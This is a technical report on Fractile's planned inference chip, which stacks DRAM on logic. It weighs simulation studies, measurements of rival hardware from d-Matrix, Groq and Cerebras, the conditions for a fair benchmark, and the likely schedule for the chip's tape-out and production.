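Fractile's target is a speed per user, but most of these studies focus on total output or average gains. The two that allow a direct comparison differ by more than a factor of ten. Davies and colleagues estimate 1,500 to 2,800 tokens per second for stacked DRAM and SRAM systems at long contexts. The best design Mo and colleagues found for a batch of four produces 494 tokens per second in total, or about 124 per user, when running DeepSeek-V3 with inputs and outputs of only 1,024 tokens. That design has as much logic area as 32 large chips.

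Bandwidth cannot explain the lower figure. By the formula for expert use, four requests need about 95 GB of parameters per step. Thirty-two chips, each with 13.1 TB per second of bandwidth, could read that amount 4,400 times per second. Mo and colleagues' result works out to 132 microseconds for each of the model's 61 layers, while Fractile's target allows only 14 microseconds per layer.

The studies differ in how they treat the time between memory reads. Davies and colleagues assume that each chip fetches its data almost perfectly in advance and that software causes no delay. Even so, quadrupling the bandwidth made decode only about three times as fast, because exchanges between chips took as long as before. Mo and colleagues model the memory and the network in more detail. In their model, messages often pass through several chips on the way, and cutting the delay of each hop to a quarter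 made small-batch decode up to 1.36 times as fast. Small reads are also inefficient, because a DRAM bank works best when the chip reads a whole row of about 2 KB, and the chip has to keep many banks busy at once. Splitting a layer among dozens of chips leaves little data to read from each bank.

Mo and colleagues' figure of 124 tokens per second is close to the 136 that conventional software reaches for GLM-5 on eight B200s. The TileRT results on the same GPUs show that better software can raise that speed several-fold. Mo and colleagues' figure is therefore probably too low for a system built for speed, and Davies and colleagues' is an upper limit. Whether Fractile reaches 1,200 tokens per second will depend on how close it gets to that limit, so fast links and efficient software matter as much as the DRAM.

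Davies and colleagues' stacked-DRAM chip may also run too hot. It combines 30 TB per second of memory bandwidth with nearly nine times the arithmetic speed of the ATLAS chip, on a die of the same size. Part of the difference in speed comes from counting 8-bit operations instead of 16-bit ones, and a newer process would help. But at 33 TB per second, the ATLAS chip already had to give up almost a third of its arithmetic speed. The heat would hardly matter when serving a few users at a time, because decode would leave most of the arithmetic units idle.

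Stacked DRAM should help more with long contexts, which Fractile emphasises, because reading the KV caches makes even a large batch depend on bandwidth. The gain for Fractile's intended work would therefore probably be higher than the 1.3 to 1.5 times simulated for 1,024 short requests. But long contexts also need more memory, and the simulated chips hold 36 to 80 GB each, against 141 GB for an H200. An operator would need more of these chips than H200s to hold the same caches, which would mean more communication between chips.

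### Yield, reliability and software

These simulations assume that every chip works. In practice, dust between the dies, slight misalignment or copper contacts that sit too low can ruin a hybrid bond. Chen and Gupta (2025), in *YAP+*, model these defects in detail and criticise earlier studies of whole systems for treating the success rate of bonding as a fixed number or leaving it out. Each added layer is another bond that can fail. If 95% of bonds succeeded, 81% of stacks with four DRAM dies would work, but only 63% of those with nine. Each failure would waste the good dies in the stack. Manufacturers can limit the waste by testing dies first and bonding only the good ones, one at a time, but they cannot leave out bad dies when they bond whole wafers.

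Mo and colleagues leave cost and yield for future work. None of the speed studies compares the cost of a stacked chip with that of a GPU, so they don't test Fractile's claim of lower cost. The nine-layer stack that is best for small batches could be too expensive, even if it is the fastest.

Reliability over years of use is equally uncertain. In a review cited by He and colleagues, heat accounts for 55% of the problems in stacked chips. A simulation can estimate the temperature of a new chip, but not how its bonds will hold up after thousands of cycles of heating and cooling. Ma and Patterson list reliability among the open research questions, along with whether the compute die should be at the top or bottom of the stack.

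The accuracy checks are also more limited than they seem. The ATLAS simulator matches a real chip with 16 TB per second of memory bandwidth, but its results for 33 and 66 TB per second are extrapolations. Mo and colleagues' model had an error below 5% against a detailed emulation of their own stacked designs and 13% against eight B200s. Karfakis and colleagues tested their model only on A100 and H100 GPUs, which have no DRAM stacked on logic.

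Software is a larger uncertainty. Every core in a GPU can read all the memory, but in most stacked designs a core has direct access only to the DRAM above it, about 5 GB in the ATLAS chip and 1 GB in He and colleagues' design. The software therefore has to divide the model so that most of the data each core needs is in its own DRAM.

The KV cache is the hardest part to place because its size keeps changing. Earlier designs reserved a fixed area for the longest context a request might reach. In an example from Li and colleagues, two short requests leave 62.5% of the reserved space empty while a third request has to wait. Their design, Helios, cuts the cache into small blocks and spreads them over all the cores. Each core calculates attention for its own blocks, and the chip combines the partial results into the exact answer. In simulation, Helios was 3.25 times as fast on average as a mix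 of GPUs and earlier near-memory designs.

Poor software could also lead a company to build the wrong chip. When Mo and colleagues left out the option of spreading experts across chips, the best large-batch design their search found had eight DRAM layers and reached the power limit. With that option, the best design had seven layers and more compute, and stayed within the limits. Software updates cannot change the number of layers once the chip is made, so Fractile has to predict how operators will divide their models before manufacturing begins.

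## Measurements of comparable chips

The nearest physical evidence for Fractile's design comes from other companies' hardware. Engineers have built small stacks of DRAM on logic and measured their bandwidth and energy use. The closest announced rival to Fractile's chip, d-Matrix's Raptor, is due in 2027, and its speeds are still projections. Independent testers have measured chips that rely on SRAM instead of stacked DRAM, and one of these systems runs a 31-billion-parameter model at nearly three times Fractile's target of 1,200 tokens per second.

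### SeDRAM and other stacked memories

SeDRAM, short for stacked embedded DRAM, is a prototype that joins a DRAM die to a logic die by hybrid bonding. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *A Stacked Embedded DRAM Array for LPDDR4/4X using Hybrid Bonding 3D Integration*, reported a bandwidth of 34 GB per second for each gigabit of memory, at 0.88 picojoules per bit. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *A True Process-Heterogeneous Stacked Embedded DRAM Structure Based on Wafer-Level Hybrid Bonding*, describe a version with four gigabits and 4,096 data lines, each running at 266 megabits per second:

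4,096 × 0.266 ÷ 8 ≈ 136 GB per second.

The HBM3 stack in the comparison has a quarter as many lines, each running 27 times as fast. It delivers 896 GB per second from 192 gigabits of memory, or only 4.7 GB per second per gigabit.

Bandwidth per gigabit determines how long a chip takes to read its whole memory once. The HBM3 stack takes 27 milliseconds and the SeDRAM prototype takes 3.7. A conventional model that filled the memory could therefore generate at most 37 tokens per second for a single user on the HBM3 stack and about 270 on the SeDRAM prototype. A later SeDRAM with several DRAM layers reached 135 GB per second per gigabit at 0.66 picojoules per bit, as Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) report in *A 135 GBps/Gbit 0.66 pJ/bit Stacked Embedded DRAM with Multilayer Arrays*. At that bandwidth, a chip could read its whole memory about 1,080 times per second, which is close to Fractile's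 target.

The two energy figures are also the ends of the range that Li et al. used for their simulated chips, so hardware measurements support that part of the simulations. He et al. put the first SeDRAM's energy efficiency at 4.35 times that of HBM3.

The weakness of this evidence is that the prototype holds only four gigabits, or half a gigabyte. The largest SeDRAM chip that Wang, Jiang and colleagues cite is a 384-core processor with 48 gigabits (6 GB) of memory and 1,596 GB per second of bandwidth. Its bandwidth per gigabit is almost the same as the prototype's, which is encouraging, but it would take 112 such chips to hold the parameters of DeepSeek-V3.

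Other companies are developing similar memories. Intel and the memory developer SAIMEMORY have demonstrated stacked DRAM wafers that use less than 0.7 picojoules per bit, according to the market research firm TrendForce. The two companies estimate that a 10 GB module would transfer 5.3 TB per second, but they have not measured this. PieceMakers, a DRAM designer backed by the Taiwanese memory maker Nanya, plans to ship DRAM stacks bonded directly to processors in 2027. Downing (2026) reports in *Nanya-backed Piecemakers bets edge AI devices will diverge from reliance on HBM* that the company is aiming mainly at edge devices. Its income currently comes from design fees.

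### d-Matrix's Raptor

The Californian company d-Matrix started with SRAM and in-memory computing, as Fractile did, and then turned to stacked DRAM. Pavehawk, its test chip for the new memory, arrived in August 2025. d-Matrix's *Going Vertical* (2026) reports that Pavehawk used about 0.4 picojoules per bit in the worst case across the voltages and temperatures tested. In November 2026, a d-Matrix engineer said that Raptor, the product that will use this memory, would come out in 2027, according to Knight's *Raptor chip stacks 3D DRAM to tackle inference memory limits* (2026).

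Most of Raptor's specifications come from a talk at the Hot Chips conference in August 2026. ServeTheHome's *d-Matrix Raptor 3D-DRAM Accelerator for Generative Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) covers the talk in detail, and HotHardware (2026) adds projected speeds for two open models, presumably on a full rack of 72 cards.

| Raptor figure | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Energy to move data between the dies | 0.35 to 0.4 picojoules per bit | Measured by d-Matrix, at least partly on test chips |
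| Memory per card | 32 GB | Design |
| Memory bandwidth per card | 100 TB/s | Design |
| GLM 5.2, 32 users | 2,121 tokens per second per user | Projection |
| Kimi K3, 32 users | 785 tokens per second per user | Projection |
| Model of about 3 trillion parameters, context of 1 million tokens | About 1,000 tokens per second per user | Projection |

Digital Citizen's *d Matrix Raptor 3D DRAM Targets 100 TB/s Bandwidth* lists only the energy figure as measured. That figure was 0.37 picojoules per bit in the August talk. Bhoja, d-Matrix's technology chief, had given 0.35 in January slides for a panel at Stanford (2026). On a slide for the same panel, AMD's Ralph Wittig put hybrid-bonded memory at about 0.2 picojoules per bit and HBM at about 3.5, so d-Matrix's result is not an outlier.

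The bandwidth is at least consistent with the rest of the design. A Raptor card consists of several chiplets, small dies that work together as one larger chip. Each chiplet has 768 working memory banks of 5.33 MB, about 4 GB in all, so a 32 GB card would need eight. Each bank delivers 32 bytes per clock cycle. At 500 million cycles per second,

8 × 768 × 32 × 500,000,000 ≈ 98 TB per second.

That clock speed fits d-Matrix's statement that the connections run at a few hundred megahertz. However, Raptor's first layout would have fallen well short of its peak bandwidth. The arithmetic units work on blocks of 128 bytes, but three banks together supply only 96 bytes per read. Fetching one block would take two reads, or 192 bytes, and waste a third of the bandwidth. The engineers' solution is to group four reads, which supply 384 bytes, or exactly three blocks.

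Raptor's 100 TB per second does not contradict the ATLAS simulations, in which a chip with 66 TB per second overheated, because Raptor's bandwidth is spread over a larger area. d-Matrix gives a density of 32.6 GB per second per square millimetre, so a whole card needs about 3,100 square millimetres, nearly four times the area of the simulated chip. On the same area as that chip, Raptor would have about 26 TB per second, between the ATLAS design that ran comfortably at 16 TB per second and the one that had to slow its arithmetic at 33.

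Raptor also has an easier cooling problem than Fractile may face. It has a single layer of DRAM, with the logic on top, next to the cooling, whereas Fractile's stack has the DRAM on top. Even so, d-Matrix limits the logic to 0.5 watts per square millimetre and plans for temperatures up to 105°C, at which the DRAM needs refreshing every 4 milliseconds. The company keeps the cost of this low by using banks with only 1,366 rows. If refreshing a row takes 40 nanoseconds, the share of time lost is

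1,366 × 40 nanoseconds ÷ 4 milliseconds ≈ 1.37%,

which is the loss d-Matrix gives. Wang and colleagues at Peking University had calculated about 10% for their hot chips.

The connections in d-Matrix's Raptor are 36 micrometres apart, which is typical of solder bumps and twelve times the spacing in SeDRAM. A square millimetre holds about 770 contacts, compared with 110,000 in SeDRAM. That is still enough for Raptor's bandwidth, even with slow data lines, because they are spread over the whole die. Fractile could therefore exceed HBM's bandwidth by a wide margin without hybrid bonding. d-Matrix describes its method as cheap and proven in high volume.

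HotHardware and ServeTheHome both wrote in August that they had not yet seen Raptor running. Nobody appears to have published a measured speed for a large language model running on any chip with DRAM stacked on its logic.

### Groq's chips in Nvidia's range

Nvidia obtained Groq's SRAM chip technology in a $20 billion deal in December 2025. The current chip, the LP30, has 500 MB of SRAM with a bandwidth of 150 TB per second. Nvidia's Groq 3 LPX rack combines 256 of these chips, for a total of 128 GB of SRAM and about 40,000 TB per second of bandwidth. The rack is in production, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

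In August 2026, Nvidia published the first outside test of the rack. Artificial Analysis ran Gemma 4 31B, a conventional model with 31 billion parameters, and measured a median of 3,431 tokens per second with a 100,000-token context. With a 10,000-token context, the median was 3,382, so the longer context did not slow the system down.

At one byte per parameter, reading the model 3,431 times per second takes about 106 TB per second, or 0.3% of the rack's bandwidth. Memory bandwidth was clearly not the limit, so a company that matched the LPX on memory alone would not match its speed. Each token took 291 microseconds, much of which probably went on arithmetic and on passing results between chips, at 0.35 microseconds per message. Nvidia credits the speed to its compiler, which plans every transfer to the exact clock cycle before the model starts running. The chips therefore never have to request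 data or wait for a free link, and can send each small piece of a result as soon as it is ready.

The test favored Nvidia in one respect. Tom's Hardware reports that Artificial Analysis sent 50 requests one after another to a private service, so the rack never had more than one user. The next-fastest provider reached 870 tokens per second on a public service shared among customers. The fourfold difference therefore reflects sharing as well as hardware.

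Nvidia has also published faster results of its own. The same model reached a median of 4,767 tokens per second on coding questions, and an on-stage demonstration reached 10,996. For models with trillions of parameters, where memory capacity matters most, Nvidia has only projections, including up to 35 times the output per megawatt when LPX racks work alongside Rubin GPUs.

### Cerebras and Corsair

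Cerebras's processor is an entire silicon wafer with 44 GB of SRAM. When the company opened its inference service in August 2024, it advertised 1,800 tokens per second for Llama 3.1 8B and 450 for Llama 3.1 70B. Willison (2024, *Cerebras Inference*) tried the live demonstration and got 1,833 tokens per second, presumably with the smaller model. Although this is an outsider's observation of a single response, it shows that Cerebras was delivering its advertised speed.

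The CS-4, which Cerebras announced in August 2026, contains three wafers. Cerebras reports more than 4,400 tokens per second on gpt-oss-120b, according to Techzine's *Cerebras launches CS-4 for faster AI inference*. The Next Web's *Cerebras launches the CS-4, its first multi-wafer system* describes the wafers as the existing design at twice the clock speed. Bandwidth doubled to 42,200 TB per second per wafer, according to ServeTheHome, while memory stayed at 44 GB. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects the change to almost double the speed per user but require much more power.

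d-Matrix's first product, Corsair, is the closest relative of the chip Fractile planned in 2024. It does arithmetic inside its SRAM with digital circuits and has been in full production since early or mid-2026. SiliconANGLE's *Chip startup d-Matrix raises $275M to speed up inference with in-memory compute* (2025) describes a card with two chips, each with 1 GB of SRAM, and 256 GB of slower external DRAM. A pair of cards has a bandwidth of about 300 TB per second, and a rack of 64 cards can hold a model of up to 100 billion parameters in SRAM. Corsair demonstrates that a company can manufacture and sell digital in-memory computing. It has no published speed per user from an independent tester to set beside those of Groq and Cerebras, only claims by d-Matrix, such as up to ten times the performance of HBM-based chips.

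| Hardware | SRAM | SRAM bandwidth | Model | Tokens per second per user | Tester and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groq 3 LPX, full rack | 128 GB | 40,000 TB/s | Gemma 4 31B, 100,000-token context | 3,431 | Artificial Analysis, published August 2026 |
| Cerebras WSE-3, one wafer | 44 GB | 21,000 TB/s | Llama 3.1, probably 8B | 1,833 | Willison, August 2024 |
| Cerebras CS-4, three wafers | 132 GB | 129,600 TB/s | gpt-oss-120b | Over 4,400 | Cerebras, August 2026 |
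| d-Matrix Corsair, one card | 2 GB | 150 TB/s | None | No independent figure | None |

### Why SRAM chips needed external DRAM

Ma and Patterson note that keeping a whole model in SRAM was still plausible when Groq and Cerebras were founded about a decade ago, but models soon outgrew it. d-Matrix estimates that an SRAM cell takes up around ten times the area of a DRAM cell. A chip has little room for more SRAM. Kampman (2026) points out in *Hot Chips 2026* that Cerebras already uses its whole wafer for logic and memory, so adding SRAM would mean fewer arithmetic circuits.

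KV caches made the shortage worse. In d-Matrix's example, 64 users with million-token contexts need about 935 GB for their caches. That would fill the SRAM of more than seven LPX racks, or 22 Cerebras wafers, before the model took up any space.

An LPX rack has 12 TB of ordinary DDR5 memory, over 90 times as much as its SRAM. Nvidia also offers ways to divide the work with Rubin GPUs. In one arrangement, the GPUs keep the KV caches in HBM and calculate attention, while the Groq chips run the feed-forward networks. The two racks have to exchange data at every full-attention layer for every token. In another, the Groq chips run only the draft model for speculative decoding.

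Cerebras plans to stack DRAM on its wafer in the CS-6, two generations after the CS-4. Fractile, d-Matrix and Cerebras have all now moved from SRAM towards stacked DRAM. This is some evidence that Fractile's new direction is sensible, but it also means that Fractile will not be the only company pursuing it.

### What Fractile has to beat

Customers can already buy fast decoding. OpenAI sells an "Ultrafast" tier of ChatGPT that runs on Cerebras hardware. On 1 December 2026, Nvidia and Cerebras announced a joint service, planned for the same year, in which Nvidia GPUs handle prefill and Cerebras wafers handle decode. Jon Peddie Research reports that Nebius plans to be the first cloud company to offer the Groq 3 LPX. GPUs have also become faster. Nvidia reports 1,000 tokens per second per user for gpt-oss on its B200. A demonstration of 1,200 tokens per second on a small model would therefore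 add little. Fractile has to combine that speed with enough memory for the largest models, at a cost its rivals can't match.

The table compares the hardware on a three-trillion-parameter model, the size d-Matrix uses in its projection. At four bits per parameter, the model takes up 1,500 GB. The last column is each device's memory capacity divided by its bandwidth.

| Hardware | Memory per device | Devices needed to hold the model | Time to read a full memory once |
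|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin GPU | 288 GB of HBM4 | 6 | About 18 milliseconds |
| d-Matrix Raptor card (design) | 32 GB of stacked DRAM | 47 | 0.32 milliseconds |
| Cerebras WSE-3 Turbo wafer | 44 GB of SRAM | 35 | 0.001 milliseconds |
| d-Matrix Corsair card | 2 GB of SRAM | 750 | 0.013 milliseconds |
| Groq LP30 chip | 0.5 GB of SRAM | 3,000, or 12 racks | 0.003 milliseconds |

At Fractile's target speed, the hardware has 0.83 milliseconds for each token. In that time, a large batch on a mixture-of-experts model reads nearly everything in memory. Full HBM is about twenty times too slow for this, so an operator has to buy many more GPUs than are needed to store the model. SRAM is tens to hundreds of times faster than necessary, so an operator who buys enough capacity also pays for unneeded bandwidth. Stacked DRAM falls between the two and is much closer to the required speed. This is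 the best argument for Fractile's design, and the multilayer SeDRAM, which can be read in full in 0.93 milliseconds, shows that hardware can achieve such a ratio of bandwidth to capacity.

Only some of this evidence applies to Fractile's chip. The energy needed to send a bit across a short vertical connection should be similar for any company that builds one well. Manufacturing yield, temperature under load and the share of peak bandwidth that software can use all depend on the particular design. So does the speed of the links between chips, which mattered so much in the Groq result. A rival's measurements or failure can't settle these points for Fractile's chip.

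### Conditions for a fair benchmark

The CS-4's speed advantage over GPUs depends heavily on which GPU system it is compared with. Cerebras advertises up to 30 times the speed of GPUs on gpt-oss-120b, but The Next Web notes that Cerebras does not name the GPU systems. If the claim refers to the CS-4's 4,400 tokens per second, those systems ran at about 150 tokens per second. Nvidia reports 1,000 for the B200, which would make the advantage 4.4 times.

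The LPX and CS-4 tests are not a fair comparison because they used different models. The LPX ran Gemma 4 31B, which uses all its parameters for every token, while the CS-4 ran gpt-oss-120b, which uses only about 5 billion, so the LPX did roughly six times as much work per token. Models also divide text into tokens differently. Artificial Analysis counted the LPX's output with one standard tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, so that a model with shorter tokens would not look faster.

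Comparisons should also use the same numerical precision. d-Matrix bases its projections on 4-bit parameters and an 8-bit KV cache. If two chips support different number formats, the tester should at least check that the answers are equally good, as Artificial Analysis and Nvidia did for the LPX. Tests with speculative decoding need the same check, and they should use the same prompts on both chips because the speedup depends on the text.

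The test should also fix the context length and the number of users. Artificial Analysis's *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* uses inputs of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 tokens and includes tests under concurrent load, which the private LPX test lacked. Its *System & Hardware Benchmarking Methodology* keeps the number of simultaneous requests constant by sending a new one as soon as another finishes. For Fractile, the most relevant tests would use contexts of 100,000 tokens or more, repeated with different numbers of users, starting at one.

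The cost depends on the number of users too:

cost per million tokens = hourly cost of the system × 1,000,000 ÷ (3,600 × users × tokens per second per user).

Suppose a system costs $100 per hour and gives each user 1,200 tokens per second. With one user, a million tokens cost $23. If the system could keep up that speed for each of 32 simultaneous users, a million tokens would cost 72 cents. The hourly cost should include the purchase price, electricity and any GPUs the system needs for prefill or attention. Ma and Patterson recommend judging performance against the total cost of ownership, average power and carbon emissions, because data centres often run out of power before space.

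Even with all of this fixed, a comparison at a single speed can mislead. SemiAnalysis found that Nvidia's GB300 rack produced 20 times as much output as H100s when each user received 40 tokens per second, and 100 times as much when each received 120. A benchmark of Fractile's chip should therefore measure total output per dollar and per megawatt at a range of speeds, including 1,200 tokens per second, and compare the results with those of the best GPU and SRAM systems on sale at the time.

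## Development so far and the path to production

Nobody outside Fractile can benchmark the chip before 2027. The company has said since early 2025 that it would deliver its first chips that year, and it has kept that target despite changing the design. By early December 2026 it had not announced a tape-out, when a finished chip design goes to the factory. If Fractile tapes out around the end of 2026, it should be able to deliver some early systems in 2027, but large-scale production that year would need almost everything to go right.

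### From an Oxford doctorate to a site in Bristol

Fractile grew out of Walter Goodwin's doctoral work at the Oxford Robotics Institute, where he was trying to build "general purpose robot brains". In the interview that BeBeez republished, Goodwin recalls that until about 2020 researchers trained a separate neural network for each problem. He came to expect that a few large models would replace them all, and that the important question would then be how to run those models at enormous scale. He doubted that existing hardware was fit for this. Goodwin, who had a background in electrical engineering, founded Fractile in 2022 while still a student. Nexithon Technologies names Yuhang Song as a second founder, but Song does not appear in the company's launch statement.

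A statement that Semiconductor Digest published in July 2024 lists senior hires from Nvidia, Arm and Imagination, a British designer of graphics processors. Fractile had 23 employees in October 2024, 32 a few months later and about 80 in February 2026. In early 2025 Goodwin estimated that a full set of hardware and software would take more than 100 people and more than $25 million, according to GIXtools. Fractile has since raised many times that sum, but its last published headcount was still below his estimate.

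Fractile opened its Bristol office in autumn 2024. In February 2026 it pledged £100 million over three years to expand in the UK, including the hardware engineering facility in Bristol. BusinessCloud also lists bases in San Francisco and Taiwan, and Nexithon Technologies reports hiring in Palo Alto and Taipei. An office in Taiwan puts engineers close to chip factories and packaging firms. Etched, an American startup that also makes inference chips, opened one to work beside its suppliers and speed up testing, according to *Partnering with Etched* by its investor Sequoia Capital.

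### Test chips

Fractile had only simulations when it launched and when Goodwin spoke to DCD a few months later, but he expected tape-outs "in the next few months". In early 2025 he told Flaherty that the company planned several test chips that year and would tape out one of them the following month.

The Next Web (2026) said in May 2026 that Fractile had disclosed "simulation and small-silicon results", which suggests that at least one test chip was made and worked well enough to measure. This is the only public mention of any results, and no figures for the chip's speed, energy use or accuracy have appeared.

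The chip almost certainly tested the SRAM design. Goodwin was describing SRAM circuits when he announced the test chips, and The Next Web's article still described arithmetic inside SRAM. In November 2026 Stanciuc wrote that Fractile's valuation was based on its technology and "prototypes", but did not describe the prototypes. They could include stacked DRAM, though nobody has reported a measurement from such a device.

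An SRAM test chip would still have been useful for developing the new product. Fractile could have used it to check the arithmetic circuits, the licensed vector processor or, if the chip was complete enough to run compiled code, the compiler's output. Fractile could not have used it to test the riskiest parts of the stacked design, which are the bonds between dies, the custom DRAM and the temperature of memory sitting on hot logic.

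Test chips are small because large ones are expensive. Goodwin told DCD that a mask set, the plates a factory uses to print a chip's layers, costs more than $10 million. Several companies can share one set for small chips, but a full-size chip needs its own. Fractile therefore planned for its first large chip to be its first product. Problems that appear only at full size, such as uneven power delivery or heat building up in the middle of the die, would first show up in the product.

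d-Matrix tested its stacked memory separately before finishing a product. Its Pavehawk test chip arrived 17 to 28 months before the 2027 release that Knight reports for Raptor. If Fractile needed the same interval, it would have had to have working stacked memory in its laboratory by about July 2026 to deliver in 2027. It may have had this without announcing it.

### How the dates have held up

Goodwin would not give DCD a product date in 2024. He began giving one in early 2025, and every later statement is consistent with it.

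| Statement | Plan | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Goodwin to DCD, late 2024 | Tape-outs within a few months | No date announced; some test-chip results by May 2026 |
| Goodwin to Flaherty, early 2025 | Several test chips in 2025 | Number unknown |
| Goodwin to Network World, early 2025 | Product chip to the factory by the end of 2026, shipping in 2027 | No tape-out announced |
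| Goodwin to Tech.eu, May 2025 | Product chip to the factory in the second half of 2026, in data centres in 2027 | No tape-out announced |
| Fractile, May and November 2026 | First commercial chip in 2027 | Not yet due |

Fractile has missed no product deadline on record. But Goodwin first gave the 2027 date for the SRAM chip, and switching to custom DRAM on a separate die would normally add a year or more. Fractile may have started on the stack well before it said so publicly, used up spare time in the original schedule, or decided to count a smaller delivery as meeting the date. A reported order from Anthropic gives the company a strong reason to keep to 2027, since Nexithon Technologies expects that hardware to be delivered the same year.

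In August 2026, Sacra wrote in its profile of Fractile that the company's software tools lower the barrier for customers "ahead of first tape-out", which suggests that the product chip had not yet gone to the factory. This is weak evidence because the profile has errors elsewhere, but it agrees with Goodwin's plan for the second half of the year.

### From tape-out to customers

After tape-out, the foundry makes the masks and builds the logic wafer layer by layer, which takes months because an advanced chip has dozens of layers and each needs many steps. A DRAM manufacturer can make the memory wafers at the same time if the memory design is also finished. Other machines then bond the dies, and a packaging firm mounts the stack on a base that connects it to a circuit board.

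Engineers next switch the chip on for the first time. They check its power supply, clocks and memory, in that order, then run small programs and finally a whole language model. Almost every large chip has faults at this stage. Software can work around some of them, while others need a change to the wiring, which the foundry can often make on half-finished wafers it has kept back. A fault in the transistors usually requires a second tape-out and another full pass through the foundry.

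Sequoia Capital says Etched was the first company of the post-ChatGPT era to successfully tape out a "full-reticle A0" chip on TSMC's leading processes. A full-reticle chip fills the largest area a lithography machine can print at once, and A0 is the first version of a chip. Sequoia has invested in Etched and so has a reason to praise it, but if the claim is right, young companies rarely get a chip of that size working the first time.

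Fractile has more to debug than Etched did, because it is designing two kinds of die that have to work together. A bad bond can look like a fault in the logic or the memory, and engineers cannot easily probe the connections once the dies are joined. Some fixes may also require changes to both dies.

A low bonding yield would hardly delay the first samples, since Fractile could pick out the few stacks that work, but it would delay volume production. If only 40% of stacks worked at first, the company would have to start 2.5 times as many as it wanted to sell, which would take extra wafers and machine time.

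Before selling the chip, Fractile has to show that the chip will last. A standard test runs chips at high temperature for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, and others heat and cool them repeatedly. These tests matter more than usual for stacked chips, because their layers expand by different amounts and strain the bonds between them. If a chip fails, engineers may have to redo the package design or even repeat tape-out.

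Customers then do their own testing. Sacra's *d-Matrix Corsair Head Start* describes this as slow, practical work in which a cloud company has to check power, cooling, rack layout, drivers and the software that serves models, and then get the purchase approved. d-Matrix had help with the racks, because it developed its reference design with the network equipment maker Arista, the chip company Broadcom and the server maker Supermicro, according to Sacra's *Inference Vendors Must Fit Infrastructure*. Fractile plans to assemble systems itself in Bristol, which gives it more control but also more work to finish before the first delivery.

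Software is the only part that customers can start on before the hardware is available. Fractile's simulator is based on QEMU, an open-source program that imitates one processor on another, so customers can use it to check whether a program runs correctly. This kind of simulator is much less useful for predicting speed, which depends on the timing of the real memory and links, so customers need the hardware to tune their programs.

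### What a 2027 delivery requires

The durations below are rough estimates for large chips on advanced processes. Fractile has not published its own.

| Stage | Duration | Total since tape-out |
|---|---|---|
| Masks and logic wafers, with DRAM wafers in parallel | 3–5 months | 3–5 months |
| Bonding, packaging and testing | 1–2 months | 4–7 months |
| First power-on and debugging, then samples to customers | 2–4 months | 6–11 months |
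| Production wafers and packaging, with reliability tests and customer trials alongside | 4–7 months | 10–18 months |

A second full tape-out would add 5 to 9 months for the redesign and another round of manufacturing. The next table applies these figures to the earliest and latest dates Goodwin gave for the product tape-out.

| | Tape-out at the start of July 2026 | Tape-out at the end of December 2026 |
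|---|---|---|
| First samples | January–June 2027 | July–December 2027 |
| Start of volume production | May 2027–January 2028 | November 2027–July 2028 |
| First samples after a second tape-out | June 2027–March 2028 | December 2027–September 2028 |
| Start of volume production after a second tape-out | October 2027–October 2028 | April 2028–April 2029 |

Delivering some chips in 2027 is quite achievable. Even a mid-2027 tape-out could produce a few samples by the end of the year if every stage went quickly. But Fractile has not specified whether "first chips" means a handful of evaluation boards or several racks serving real users.

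Some of Fractile's backers seem to expect more than samples. A HedgeCo.Net article, *Fractile Raised $720 Million in a Series C* (2026), reports a "platform ramp targeted for the second half of 2027", meaning a steady increase in production. It attributes the target to unnamed "investors", possibly including Georgian, the only investor it cites by name as a source (for the list of returning backers). Fractile itself has promised only a first chip in 2027.

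If Fractile tapes out at the end of 2026, it could ramp production in 2027 only if every stage took close to the shortest time and the chip needed no second tape-out. The 2027 target is reasonable if Fractile taped out in the summer without announcing it. Based on the public evidence, volume production is more likely in 2028.

Other companies' schedules suggest the same. Bolt Graphics, a Californian startup, taped out a test chip in 2026 and plans to increase production in the last quarter of 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Bolt Graphics tapes out its first Zeus GPU test chip*. The test chip uses an older 12-nanometre process. d-Matrix unveiled Corsair in November 2024 and announced full production 19 months later, in June 2026. If Fractile took that long after first samples in the second half of 2027, it would reach full production in 2029. This comparison may be too pessimistic, because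 a lack of orders can also delay full production.

Fractile has not yet announced a tape-out, but some rivals have completed one. Etched taped out its first chip in 2026, and Tensordyne taped out a 3-nanometre inference processor the same year. According to Converge Digest, Tensordyne can now move from simulation to testing real silicon, but its performance claims still need independent benchmarks.

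More money can shorten parts of the schedule, but it can't get a wafer through the factory in a few weeks or shorten a 1,000-hour test. Fractile can now afford to buy a second mask set or to build test chips and the product in parallel. The Next Web reported that the May 2026 round was meant to cover tape-out, software and work with early customers, but not a full production ramp. According to Nexithon Technologies, the November round will pay for the first shipments.

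### Who will make the chip

Fractile has not said who will make the logic or the DRAM, or who will bond them. Goodwin told DCD that production chips would use "cutting-edge FinFET nodes" (processes with fin-shaped transistors). Soon afterwards, he told Flaherty that the process would be advanced but not the newest. Both remarks concern the SRAM chip. TSMC is still the most likely choice for the logic, since Fractile's engineers know its design rules from the test chips.

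Fractile's description of its manufacturing has changed. In 2024 it promised to use unmodified foundry processes. In a May 2026 statement quoted by VKTR, it said it had worked since its founding on everything from AI research to "foundry process innovation". A stack of custom DRAM and logic may well need new manufacturing steps. If so, it would depend on the foundry's cooperation and take longer to reach a good yield.

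SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all HBM and most other DRAM. A chip company that wants a custom stack could also look to smaller suppliers, such as the DRAM designer PieceMakers, whose shares began trading in Taipei in September 2026, according to Downing. No public information connects PieceMakers to Fractile.

### Avoiding the HBM shortage

Fractile hopes that a chip without HBM will avoid the shortage that holds back its competitors. This hope is partly justified, because its design should need neither finished HBM stacks, which Nvidia and other large customers have ordered far in advance, nor the interposers that connect those stacks to the processor.

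Fractile also needs much less memory than a large GPU maker. If each chip held 64 GB, like the standard chip in Mo and colleagues' simulations, 10,000 chips would use 640,000 GB of DRAM. That is about as much as 31 Nvidia racks hold, each with 72 Rubin GPUs and 288 GB per GPU, and a mid-sized DRAM manufacturer could supply it.

Persuading a manufacturer to take the job is harder. DRAM factories make money by producing huge numbers of identical chips, whereas a custom design needs its own masks, tests and engineers for a small order from a company that has never shipped a product. When memory is scarce, factories can sell everything they make to established customers. HBM and ordinary DRAM compete for factory space, so a severe HBM shortage can also make other DRAM harder to get.

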